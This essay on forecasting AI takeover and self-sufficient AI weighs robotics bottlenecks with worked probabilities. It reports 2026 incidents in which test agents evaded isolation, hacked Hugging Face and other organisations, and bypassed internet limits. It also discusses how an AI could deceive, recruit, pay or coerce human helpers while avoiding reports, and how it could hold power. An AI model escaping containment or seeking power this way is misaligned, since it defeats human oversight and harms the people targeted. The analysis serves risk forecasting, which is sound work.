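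In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the same thesis, Narayanan gives radiology as a case where AI's ability has had little effect. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because machines would do better within five years. Projections now show the profession growing for decades, and Narayanan doesn't think this is because of some identified skill at which radiologists still beat AI.

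Radiology shows that institutions can give a capable machine only a small role. It is a weaker guide to an AI that seeks power, because such an AI could deceive people or break in instead of waiting for a hospital to adopt it. dkalish also expects profit and the race between the United States and China to reduce the obstacles to adoption. So Narayanan and Kapoor have a good reply to anyone who thinks ability alone is enough. Karnofsky doesn't think that, and he devotes an appendix to how AIs might get the property and allies they lack.

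A 2025 study by RAND, a US research institute, examined whether AI could cause human extinction. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team began from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it by examining nuclear war, disease and climate change. Firing all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave over 800,000, and a few thousand survivors could eventually repopulate the planet. The team couldn't rule out extinction through a combination of engineered diseases, or through the industrial production of greenhouse gases far stronger than carbon dioxide, but judged every route immensely hard.

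Vermeer lists four things an AI would need in order to succeed:

- an objective that involves extinction
- control of the key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it is doing
- the ability to carry on without people

The second and fourth steps are physical. But an AI could control a chemical plant through its computers and its staff, so only the fourth clearly requires robots or something like them. The fourth is necessary because some communities would isolate themselves, and somebody would have to go after them after the rest of society had collapsed.

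Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI in control would have no reason to hurry and could order some people to kill others, as governments have done in past genocides. If that is right, the decisive step is gaining control, and the difficulties RAND describes arise mostly afterwards. So a forecaster can't lower her probability of permanent loss of control much just because killing everyone is difficult, though the reply doesn't show that gaining control is easy.

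### Getting into other people's computers

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's investigation, published in August 2026, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board. About 700 of them joined the attack, which ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found out on 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

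*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that three of Anthropic's models got into the systems of real organisations during evaluations the company had misconfigured, and that code from one model ran on 15 outside systems. In September, an agent in an OpenAI training run bypassed its internet restrictions and questioned an outside chatbot, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026). OpenAI stopped that run and paused other work in which its most capable models use tools.

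No robot was involved in any of these cases, and the agents reached the outside systems without anyone's help. The incidents also count against the idea that the risks of AI begin only at deployment, since all of them happened while companies were training or testing models. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that giving an agent tools and a network connection is a form of deployment, and that the companies' controls were the part that failed. That seems fair, but it means that an AI's "environment" includes other people's computers before any customer has used the AI.

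METR thought the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked, so this wasn't a bid for power. The agents also gained no independence, because they were still running on OpenAI's machines, and OpenAI moved to contain them once it knew. The AIs Karnofsky describes would need a place to run where no one could contain them.

It is hard to judge from incidents how often models might attack without being asked, because companies report only what they notice. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports a UK AI Security Institute test of this with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on simulated targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The public version of Astra has those safeguards, so the figures are better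 evidence of the model's tendencies than of what its users will see.

Money should be easier to get than secure servers. Karnofsky notes that renting a server doesn't require anyone to turn up in person, and AIs could earn money by trading or selling software. There is less evidence that AIs can run a business well. Around New Year 2026, Cotra said Claude Opus 4.5 could not yet manage a profitable vending machine, and attributed such failures to weak long-term memory and weak learning on the job. Companies have released much stronger models since then, but a roboticist has no special knowledge of whether those weaknesses remain.

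### Persuading, paying and threatening people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the best test so far of whether AI can persuade better than skilled people. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, a participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI or a person for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Participants weren't told which they were talking to. The researchers measured how much more opinions shifted after these discussions than after a chat on a neutral topic.

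| Human persuaders | Points they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and stood to win up to £1,000. The researchers then let 43 of them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place. This narrowed the gap from 6.0 points to 4.1 in an analysis that measured the AI separately in each experiment, but the debaters' own improvement could have been due to chance.

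The AI normally wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared only when the researchers held it to messages of about 55 words and made it wait 92 seconds. The slowed AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The total number of claims was a better predictor of how far opinions moved than the number of accurate claims, and participants could hardly tell which claims were false.

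The AI was no more persuasive per word than a good debater, which fits Narayanan's argument that most tasks aren't like chess, where extra computing gives a machine an enormous lead. But outside an experiment, an AI isn't limited to human writing speed, and it can hold thousands of conversations at once.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, and canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity increased it by 7 pence.

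When the researchers asked people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. Hackenburg and colleagues add that an AI has to reach people before it can persuade them, that their participants were paid to sit through long conversations, and that the persuaders were all strangers to the participants.

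These results are a poor measure of how easily an AI could recruit accomplices. People risk little by changing their minds about a policy or giving away 20 pence, but they might go to prison for hiding an AI from the authorities. The experiments also measure average responses, and a bid for power may need only a few unusual people.

Suppose that one person in 1,000 would knowingly help, and that one in 100 would report the approach. If the AI contacts 5,000 people, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.999^5000, or about 99%. It can also expect about 50 reports. If each person's response is independent of the others', then

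P(first helper comes before first report) = 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.01) = 1/11

or about 9%. An AI that can talk to thousands of people is almost certain to find a helper but is unlikely to stay secret, unless the authorities treat the reports as one more online scam.

A job offer that looks honest changes both rates. A person who rents an office or installs servers for a small company doesn't need to know that an AI is behind it, has little reason to report anything, and wants only to be paid. Payment may therefore matter more than persuasion in the early stages, but Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments don't measure its effect. Karnofsky also expects threats and blackmail, which nobody could ethically test in the same way.

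Robotics knowledge matters here only if the helpers have to do skilled manual work, such as building a laboratory device, rather than tasks like leasing an office. In the Hong trial, a chatbot's advice wasn't enough to make novices competent.

### Holding power while people do the work

Cotra thinks AIs could control the world while people still did its physical work. If so, AI could take over before it can do without human workers, perhaps long before. Human rulers depend on other people's labor in the same way. A dictator can't run a power station, and he keeps his position because the people who can run it keep coming to work.

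In the Cotra and Lee debate, Lee hopes that people would refuse to take an AI's orders. Whether they would depends partly on whether they know that an AI is giving them. If AIs had gained their influence through companies and officials, an electrician's day might look much as it does now, with the same employer and pay, and he would have nothing obvious to refuse.

A reader of Karnofsky's post objected that people would resist an AI takeover more readily than they take sides in a civil war, because a takeover would be bad for virtually everyone, but conceded that humanity has a poor record of uniting against shared problems. Karnofsky thinks AIs could keep people unsure how serious the threat was until the AIs could defend themselves, which would weaken the motive to unite. Narayanan proposes strengthening institutions in advance, including a free press and fair labour markets. He warns that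 many proposed defences against superintelligence would concentrate power in companies and governments. If he is right, those defences could also make a bid for power easier, because an AI would have fewer people to win over or deceive.

Rulers usually need some means of force, and machines can supply it with far less dexterity than a plumber needs. A drone has to fly and find its target, but it doesn't have to grip anything, so a roboticist's doubts about robot hands are a poor reason to dismiss this part of the danger. Arming, charging and repairing drones does require hands, though, so at this stage an AI would probably depend on human mechanics even if it had no human soldiers.

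If an AI depends on people, they have leverage over it. Power-station staff, for example, can stop work if they understand what is happening. People's leverage depends on how many of them the AI needs.

### Self-sufficient AI

Self-sufficient AI would remove that leverage, because by Cotra's definition it could continue copying itself even if every person died. She introduced the term because people keep arguing about whether AGI already exists, and she wanted a milestone that nobody could weaken by redefining it.

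With people gone, the AIs would first have to keep the existing machines running by repairing power lines, cooling the buildings and replacing failed chips. For a while they could use better software to run more copies on the same chips, but those gains would eventually run out. They would then have to mine quartz pure enough for chip-making, turn it into wafers, print circuits on them and build new data centres and power stations. Over longer periods they would need new materials as old ones became scarce, and protection from solar storms and their own industrial pollution. Cotra says today's AIs clearly can't do this.

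In an essay published at the start of 2026, she wrote that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. She thinks that if a plague killed everyone in early 2036, the AI population could probably keep growing for centuries. Lee puts the chance of a self-sufficient AI population within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

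Cotra's reasons have more to do with AI's intelligence than with robot hardware. Factories are already making thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots. These aren't very useful yet, and she suspects this is because the AI controlling them isn't good enough, which she thinks was also the problem with self-driving cars. Large models and plenty of data are now improving robots as they improved chatbots. She told 80,000 Hours that in the early 2030s AI will probably beat every human expert at remote work. Such AI could use human labour to build robots and, within a year or two, control enough of them to run the factories that make its own chips. She expects regulation, culture and physical bottlenecks to delay adoption within the AI industry by no more than a couple of years.

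Lee thinks robots' bodies are also inadequate, and not only because their hands are clumsy. A person can work for decades on food and rest, while a prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. He compares a robot with human abilities to an artificial bird. Engineers have built aircraft that outdo birds in some respects, but nobody is close to building a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and lands on a branch, and a robot hand that heals after a cut may be just as far off.

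Astra's gains over earlier models on simulated robots support Cotra on one point, since a better model made the same robots much more useful. But simulated motors don't wear out, so the result doesn't address Lee's point about repair.

### How long the robots would take

Cotra asked Lee whether, if everyone agreed that a robot's body was good enough, they should simply extrapolate the growth in production. Lee agreed that manufacturing costs fall predictably as output grows. Suppose factories make 10,000 adequate robots in the first year, a number Cotra used for today's humanoids, and none of them ever breaks. If output then doubles every year, the total after n years is

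10,000 × (2^n − 1)

| Robots needed | Output doubles every year | Output triples every year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 10 years | 7 years |
| 100 million | 13 years | 9 years |
| 1 billion | 17 years | 11 years |

Lee expects 10 to 20 years to pass between a working prototype and 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots, which is about what the middle column gives. So he and Cotra could largely agree on the speed of manufacturing. But Cotra would count those years from roughly now, because she thinks existing robot bodies may already be adequate and need better AI to control them, while Lee would count from the completion of a prototype that he thinks doesn't exist yet.

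Her dates still require fast growth. If output doubles yearly from 10,000 robots in 2026, about 1.3 million will exist by the end of 2032. To reach 10 million two years later, the stock would have to grow about 2.8-fold a year. The world's stock of AI chips has recently grown a little faster than that, but robots, unlike chips, have moving joints.

Lee gives the example of a robot that has to go back to the factory after a week because a motor in its elbow has worn down. The number of robots at work can't exceed the number that factories make or overhaul each year multiplied by how many years each one lasts. Keeping 10 million robots at work would take 2 million replacements or overhauls a year if they last five years, and 520 million if they last a week. Roboticists know a lot about wear, and their figures could move the forecast date of self-sufficiency by many years.

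The quality of robots can also change how many are needed. Lee says plenty of cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks if people redesigned machines to have bigger knobs. He therefore treats the number of humanoid robots as the sign to watch, and says he would admit he was wrong if that number rose rapidly. Cotra would move her dates for the robot route later if general-purpose robotics stopped improving over the next couple of years.

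### How many people an AI needs

Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people now sustain the world's AI systems, and Lee didn't dispute the figure. Cotra would like someone to track the number as it falls.

The number of people an AI would need affects how it could secure them. If it needed tens of millions of workers across many countries, they would have to be willing or unaware. Once the number is in the thousands or hundreds, Cotra says, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough. That point comes before complete self-sufficiency, so a forecaster who watches only for self-sufficiency would miss it. Cotra suggests asking whether an AI would need a million people, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000.

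Lee doubts that the number will fall that far. Some of the work involves mining, logging, climbing telephone poles or crawling under floors to connect cables. If a mine in Chile supplies something essential, someone has to be there to do whatever the machines can't. He also expects companies to prefer specialised robots that do 95 to 99% of a job, with people carrying parts to them and repairing them.

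If 20 million people sustain AI today and machines take over all but a few per cent of their work, the number left is:

| Share of the work that machines do | People still needed |
|---|---|
| 95% | 1 million |
| 99% | 200,000 |
| 99.9% | 20,000 |
| 99.995% | 1,000 |

On Lee's path, an AI would still need hundreds of thousands of people, and more if the AI population grew at the same time. To reduce that number to the thousands that Cotra considers dangerous, machines would have to handle nearly all of the unusual cases too. Roboticists tend to be most pessimistic about this last percentage point, so their doubt applies strongly here.

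Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, raised the related difficulty that companies have a strong reason to automate chip plants but much less reason to automate the thousands of suppliers behind them. Every essential supplier is a weak link. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do the suppliers' work, because AI learned programming, conversation, essays and history at about the same time, from one broad body of training data. No such body of data exists for robots yet, so her argument depends on her expectation that somebody will create one.

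### Biological machines

Cotra thinks AIs might also become self-sufficient without large robots. She imagines superintelligent systems in a data centre directing people and robots in laboratory research until they produce small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Eventually the AIs might run inside microscopic, bacteria-like machines that could copy themselves within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen. Such machines are also how the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's book could act on the world so soon.

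Bacteria show that something can copy itself quickly from common materials, but not that anybody could design a self-copying system that does an AI's computing, or how many years of experiments that would take. Lee thinks a sufficiently intelligent AI would probably work something out, but might need a different kind of technology that takes decades. Cotra finds it hard to give this route a very low probability. Neither offers a calculation, and none seems possible at the moment.

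A roboticist's doubts about motors, batteries and grip have no bearing on this route. The relevant experts are biologists and chemists, whose answer depends on how many rounds of experiments the work would take and whether an AI could get laboratories to do them. A forecaster who thinks the route is at all likely should forecast it separately, because if she applies a roboticist's estimate of 50 years to every way an AI could do without people, she gives this route no chance of working sooner.

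### The stages a roboticist can speak to

For the first two stages, the forecaster should ask security researchers how well companies contain their agents, and fraud investigators how readily people do odd jobs for employers they have never met. Roboticists have no special expertise on either question. At the third stage, they can help estimate how many people an AI would still need and how well it could maintain its own drones, but the main question, whether the workers would find out and refuse, is political.

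Roboticists know most about the fourth stage, at least on the route that uses robots. They can say how long a robot hand lasts in daily use and what share of repairs a machine could do unaided. Chip engineers and mine managers know which repairs matter. Cotra points out that an AI trying to survive would have to become self-sufficient before killing everyone, or it would destroy itself too. A convincing argument that good robots are 50 years away is therefore a reason to forecast a later date for extinction caused by such an AI, unless the biological route comes first. It is a much weaker reason to forecast a later takeover, and Cotra says we shouldn't wait for self-sufficient AI before putting safeguards in place.

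## Turn the findings into a changed forecast

After sorting a roboticist's doubts and finding the physical steps, a forecaster can work out how far to move each forecast. The numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose she gives a 50% chance that human-level cognitive AI, able to do whatever a person can do through a computer, will exist by the end of 2035. If it does, she thinks it 60% likely that capable general robots will exist by then too, meaning robots that can do nearly all manual work and are numerous enough to run an economy. A roboticist explains how quickly robot hands wear out and how long tests take, and talks her down from 60% to 20%. Her forecasts for 2035 change like this:

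| Event by 2035 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | 50% | 50% |
| Self-sufficient AI | 30% | 10% |
| AI takeover | 4% | 3% |

She assumes that human-level cognitive AI could do AI research on existing chips. Robots don't enter that calculation, so the forecast stays at 50%.

Self-sufficient AI needs both the AI and the robots, so she multiplies their probabilities, which gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% before the conversation and 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% after it. She leaves out self-copying biological machines.

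For takeover, she thinks the chance is 10% if cognitive AI arrives along with capable robots and 5% if it arrives without them. She ignores takeover by any weaker AI. The forecast averages the two cases, weighted by how likely each is:

P(takeover) = P(AI) × [P(robots | AI) × 0.10 + P(no robots | AI) × 0.05]

Her probability of takeover is 0.5 × (0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05) = 4% before the conversation and 0.5 × (0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 3% afterwards. If she trusts the roboticist only halfway and lowers her probability for robots to 40%, her probability of self-sufficient AI is 20% and her probability of takeover is 3.5%.

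### When robots' failures count against the AI

An AI that could do every remote job could also steer a robot, so clumsy robots may be a sign that such AI is further off. The 50% should stay the same only if robots' failures are no evidence about cognitive AI. The strength of evidence is measured by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

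Suppose she thinks robots would be as clumsy as they are now in 72% of the futures where cognitive AI arrives by 2035, and in 90% of the futures where it doesn't. Bayes' rule multiplies her odds by 0.72 / 0.90 = 0.8, so odds of 1 to 1 become 0.8 to 1, and her probability of cognitive AI by 2035 falls from 50% to 0.8 / 1.8 = 44.4%. Her probability of self-sufficient AI falls to 0.444 × 0.2 = 8.9%, and her probability of takeover falls to 0.444 × 0.06 = 2.7%.

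For AI that does only AI research, the ratio should be closer to 1. At 0.95, the 50% would drop only to 49%.

She should apply the ratio only to what she has just learned. If she already knew how badly robots fold shirts when she chose 50%, lowering the figure for that reason would count the evidence twice.

### The number that matters most

The takeover forecast depends heavily on the 5% chance of a takeover by cognitive AI without capable robots. The table varies that number and holds the others fixed.

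| Chance of takeover without robots | Before the conversation | After it | After it, with the ratio of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| 2% | 3.4% | 1.8% | 1.6% |
| 5% | 4.0% | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| 8% | 4.6% | 4.2% | 3.7% |
| 10% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 4.4% |

If a takeover is impossible without robots, the drop from 60% to 20% after the conversation cuts her takeover forecast by two thirds, as it did for self-sufficient AI. If robots make no difference to the danger, her takeover forecast stays the same.

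Other inputs have less effect on how far the roboticist should move her forecast. With the 5% fixed, varying his 20% from 0% to 60% keeps the probability of takeover between 2.5% and 4%. A likelihood ratio of 0.5 instead of 0.8 gives 2%. The original 50% strongly affects the size of the forecast, but it scales the figures before and after the conversation equally.

So a roboticist can't supply the most important input. It depends on how well companies contain their AI and whether workers would obey an AI, and she could defend an estimate of either 1% or 9%.

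### Ask again, supposing the AI has arrived

A roboticist's date for capable robots usually assumes that people will keep doing the research at about today's pace. The forecaster needs the roboticist's estimate of how long capable robots would take once cognitive AI has arrived.

Confusing the two can be a large mistake. Suppose the roboticist's 20% was his overall chance of capable robots by 2035. Suppose he also gives cognitive AI only a 20% chance by then, and gives robots a 10% chance if it doesn't arrive. Then

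0.20 = 0.2 × P(robots | AI) + 0.8 × 0.10

and P(robots | AI) is 0.12 / 0.2, or 60%. This is the figure she started with. They agree about robots and disagree only about AI, so she would have cut her forecast of self-sufficient AI from 30% to 10% by misreading him.

If he has never thought about the conditional question, she can build an answer from the date he does have. Let T be the number of years from the start of 2027 that people would need to develop capable robots by themselves, a the number of years until cognitive AI arrives, and s the factor by which it speeds up the remaining work. Robots then arrive after

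a + (T − a) / s years

With T = 30 and s = 4, AI that arrives after two years leaves 28 years of work, which takes seven, and the robots arrive at the end of 2035. Any later and they miss the deadline. If the AI is equally likely to arrive at any moment in those nine years, the chance of robots in time is 2/9, or 22%. Other combinations give:

| Time people would need alone | AI doubles the pace | 4 times the pace | 8 times the pace |
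|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 0% | 59% | 83% |
| 30 years | 0% | 22% | 67% |
| 40 years | 0% | 0% | 51% |

The zeros are too low, because the formula treats rough guesses as exact. But the table shows that her 60% and his 20% could come from a ten-year disagreement about how long people would need. It also shows that the speed-up matters as much as his date. If the work would take people 30 years, going from four times the pace to eight raises the forecast slightly more than taking ten years off the work. The roboticist knows best how long the work would take people, but the speed-up depends partly on what the AI can do.

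AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, part of a scenario of very fast AI progress, also begins by estimating how long people would take, without AI's help, to get from each level of AI ability to the next.

Published forecasts about robots make different assumptions. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) suppose that robots become able to do most manual work and that demand surges at the end of 2027. They think production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. They assume that ordinary engineers and managers, not advanced AI, run the factories, and they mostly leave out robots that build robots.

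To use their figures, the forecaster has to ask which delays an AI could shorten. A new factory in China takes six to nine months to build, at best. Another limit is the supply of planetary reducers, gearboxes that trade a motor's speed for force. Manufacturers make about 3 million a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids at six each. An AI might design a robot that needs fewer reducers, or organise new gearbox plants sooner, but somebody would still have to build the plants.

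Metaculus has shown a 74% chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn new tasks will cost under $20,000 before 2030. That forecast isn't conditional on cognitive AI, and a robot could meet the description without being able to work in a mine, so the 74% shouldn't replace her 60%.

Conditional forecasts can also show where two people disagree. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how likely it was that, for two years before 2029, AI would progress at three times its 2018–2024 pace. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When asked to suppose that AI had beaten human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the experts said 20.5% and the superforecasters 18%. Most of their disagreement had been about whether AI would beat researchers at such projects.

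The experts and superforecasters also disagreed about the effects on society. They forecast events such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year. The experts' median was above 18% for each event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups raised their forecasts when told to suppose a threefold acceleration, but the gap remained. The superforecasters doubted that AI would have such effects partly because of physical barriers. With 18 participants, and some forecasts differing by several orders of magnitude, the medians are fragile. But the results suggest that evidence about AI research alone wouldn't lead the groups to agree.

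### Ten factors, one of them robots

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) multiplied ten probabilities to get the estimate in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They wrote it for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, which defined AGI as AI that could do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. They took that cost to be $25 an hour, including a robot body where the job needs one. Neither was a roboticist. Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI.

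Each of their probabilities assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded:

- 60% that somebody invents the algorithms
- 40% that AI can learn faster than people do
- 16% that running it costs under $25 an hour
- 60% that cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers
- 46% that the supply of chips and power grows enough
- 70%, 90%, 70%, 90% and 95% that regulation, delay caused by AI, war, pandemics and depressions don't derail progress

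The factors multiply to 0.4%, and the one for robots looks reasonable. They imagine AI doing a tenth of the world's work, equal to 500 million people working 2,000 hours a year, with four fifths of it needing robots. Robots would then work 800 billion hours a year. If each robot lasts 20,000 hours, factories have to make 40 million a year. At $10 per hour of work for the body, each robot can cost $200,000.

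Both targets look easier now than they did in 2023. Unitree's $13,500 humanoid can't yet do a labourer's job, but it would meet the $10-an-hour target if it lasted 1,350 hours. Denain and Rivière's figure of 5 to 10 million humanoids a year in 2030 would have to grow only four- to eightfold by 2043 to meet the other target. Some roboticists would still call 60% generous.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders include robots in their forecast because they expect AI without bodies to have a limited effect. It would mainly replace jobs that are entirely electronic and pay over $25 an hour, and about 90% of workers earn less than that. They tell readers who think AI doesn't need bodies to set the probability for robots to 100%. That raises the forecast to 0.67%, so it stays below 1% even without the robot requirement.

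But doubts about robots also affect other factors. To justify 60% for algorithms, they review four unsolved problems, three of which involve moving through the world: walking, simulating a worm and driving. The fourth is reading medical scans. Their doubts about fast learning also fit driving, where practice is slow and expensive, much better than programming. A forecaster who wants the probability of automated AI research has to estimate those factors again. She can also drop the requirement for far more chips, which they included so that AI could do a tenth of the world's work. The 90% figures in this table are invented.

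| Change, each added to the one above | Result |
|---|---|
| Their ten factors | 0.4% |
| Robots aren't needed | 0.67% |
| A huge increase in chips and power isn't needed | 1.4% |
| Algorithms and fast learning are each 90% likely | 4.9% |
| Affordable running costs are 90% likely | 27% |

The last change matters most and has nothing to do with robots. Their 16% starts from an estimate that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second, at least 10,000 times what Erdil's estimate implies. Anyone who accepts the higher estimate should keep the 16%.

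Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to the essay that a powerful enough AI could use existing robot bodies, while a weak one would need bodies far better than ours. Sanders responded that today's robots couldn't do most jobs even if a human-level mind controlled them. He pointed out that remotely controlled robots are rare, although plenty of people would operate one for a dollar an hour. Christiano explained that by "powerful" he meant AI well above human level, and that he assumed human-level AI would need cheap, humanlike bodies.

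Christiano and Sanders disagreed little about robots, and much of the gap between their forecasts came from forecasting different events. Christiano called robots a digression and said the bigger question was whether automating research would make everything else arrive radically sooner. He prefers to forecast Transformative AI and considers the contest's definition extreme. Sanders answered that the contest had supplied the definition. He would have put higher odds on AI as smart as people, or on AI that more than doubled the world's output.

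Christiano also objected to multiplying the factors, because success in one can make up for a shortfall in another, as when better algorithms reduce the need for chips. He compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above average by requiring each one to be above its own average. That gives 1/2^5, or about 3%, when the true chance is a half. Sanders replied that the probabilities being multiplied already assume the earlier steps have succeeded. That answers a complaint about treating the factors as independent, but it doesn't allow for excellent AI making up for mediocre robot hands.

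### Giving the roboticist no weight

A forecaster who concludes from this case that robots don't matter can make the opposite mistake. Setting the probability for robots to 100% is right for a forecast of automated AI research, but wrong for the contest's event, which covers nearly all valuable tasks, including nursing and laying pipes.

In the invented example, ignoring the roboticist leaves her forecast for self-sufficient AI at 30%, instead of the 10% she reached after listening to him. Treating robots as certain raises it to 50%. If she ignores him, she also loses what he knows about learning from slow and expensive feedback, which applies to some desk work too. She can guard against this by writing down, before they talk, an answer from him that would change each number. If she can't think of one for self-sufficient AI, she has already decided to ignore him on that question.

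### Questions for a roboticist

| Question | What the answer would change |
|---|---|
| Which of your doubts would remain if the machine wrote code and had no body? | Automated AI research. If he names a doubt that applies to code and that she hadn't considered, she lowers the 50%. |
| With a skilled person at the controls, what can today's best robot still not do? | All three forecasts. The more it can do, the further she lowers the likelihood ratio. |
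| Suppose that in 2031 an AI could do everything in your job that happens on a computer. When would robots do nearly all manual work? | Self-sufficient AI, and takeover to a lesser extent. This replaces the 20%. |
| If design, programming and analysis took no time, how long would the rest of your research take? | Self-sufficient AI. If the answer is over half as long as now, AI couldn't double the pace, and capable robots by 2035 become very unlikely. |
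| Could anybody build a hand as good as a person's for $100 million? | Self-sufficient AI. In her debate with Lee, Cotra wanted to know this. If so, the problem is only cost. If nobody knows how, the wait is longer. |
| Could other sensors make up for a poor sense of touch, as laser ranging helps a driverless car? | Self-sufficient AI. If they could, she raises the 20%, because robots wouldn't have to copy human skin. |
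| Would a simple gripper do for most of the work? | Self-sufficient AI. Tesla's current robot has about 50 actuators in each hand, and designs that complex could triple the number of gearboxes a robot needs. |
| What could machines that only fly or drive do for an AI that had human mechanics? | Takeover. If they could do a great deal, she raises the 5%. |
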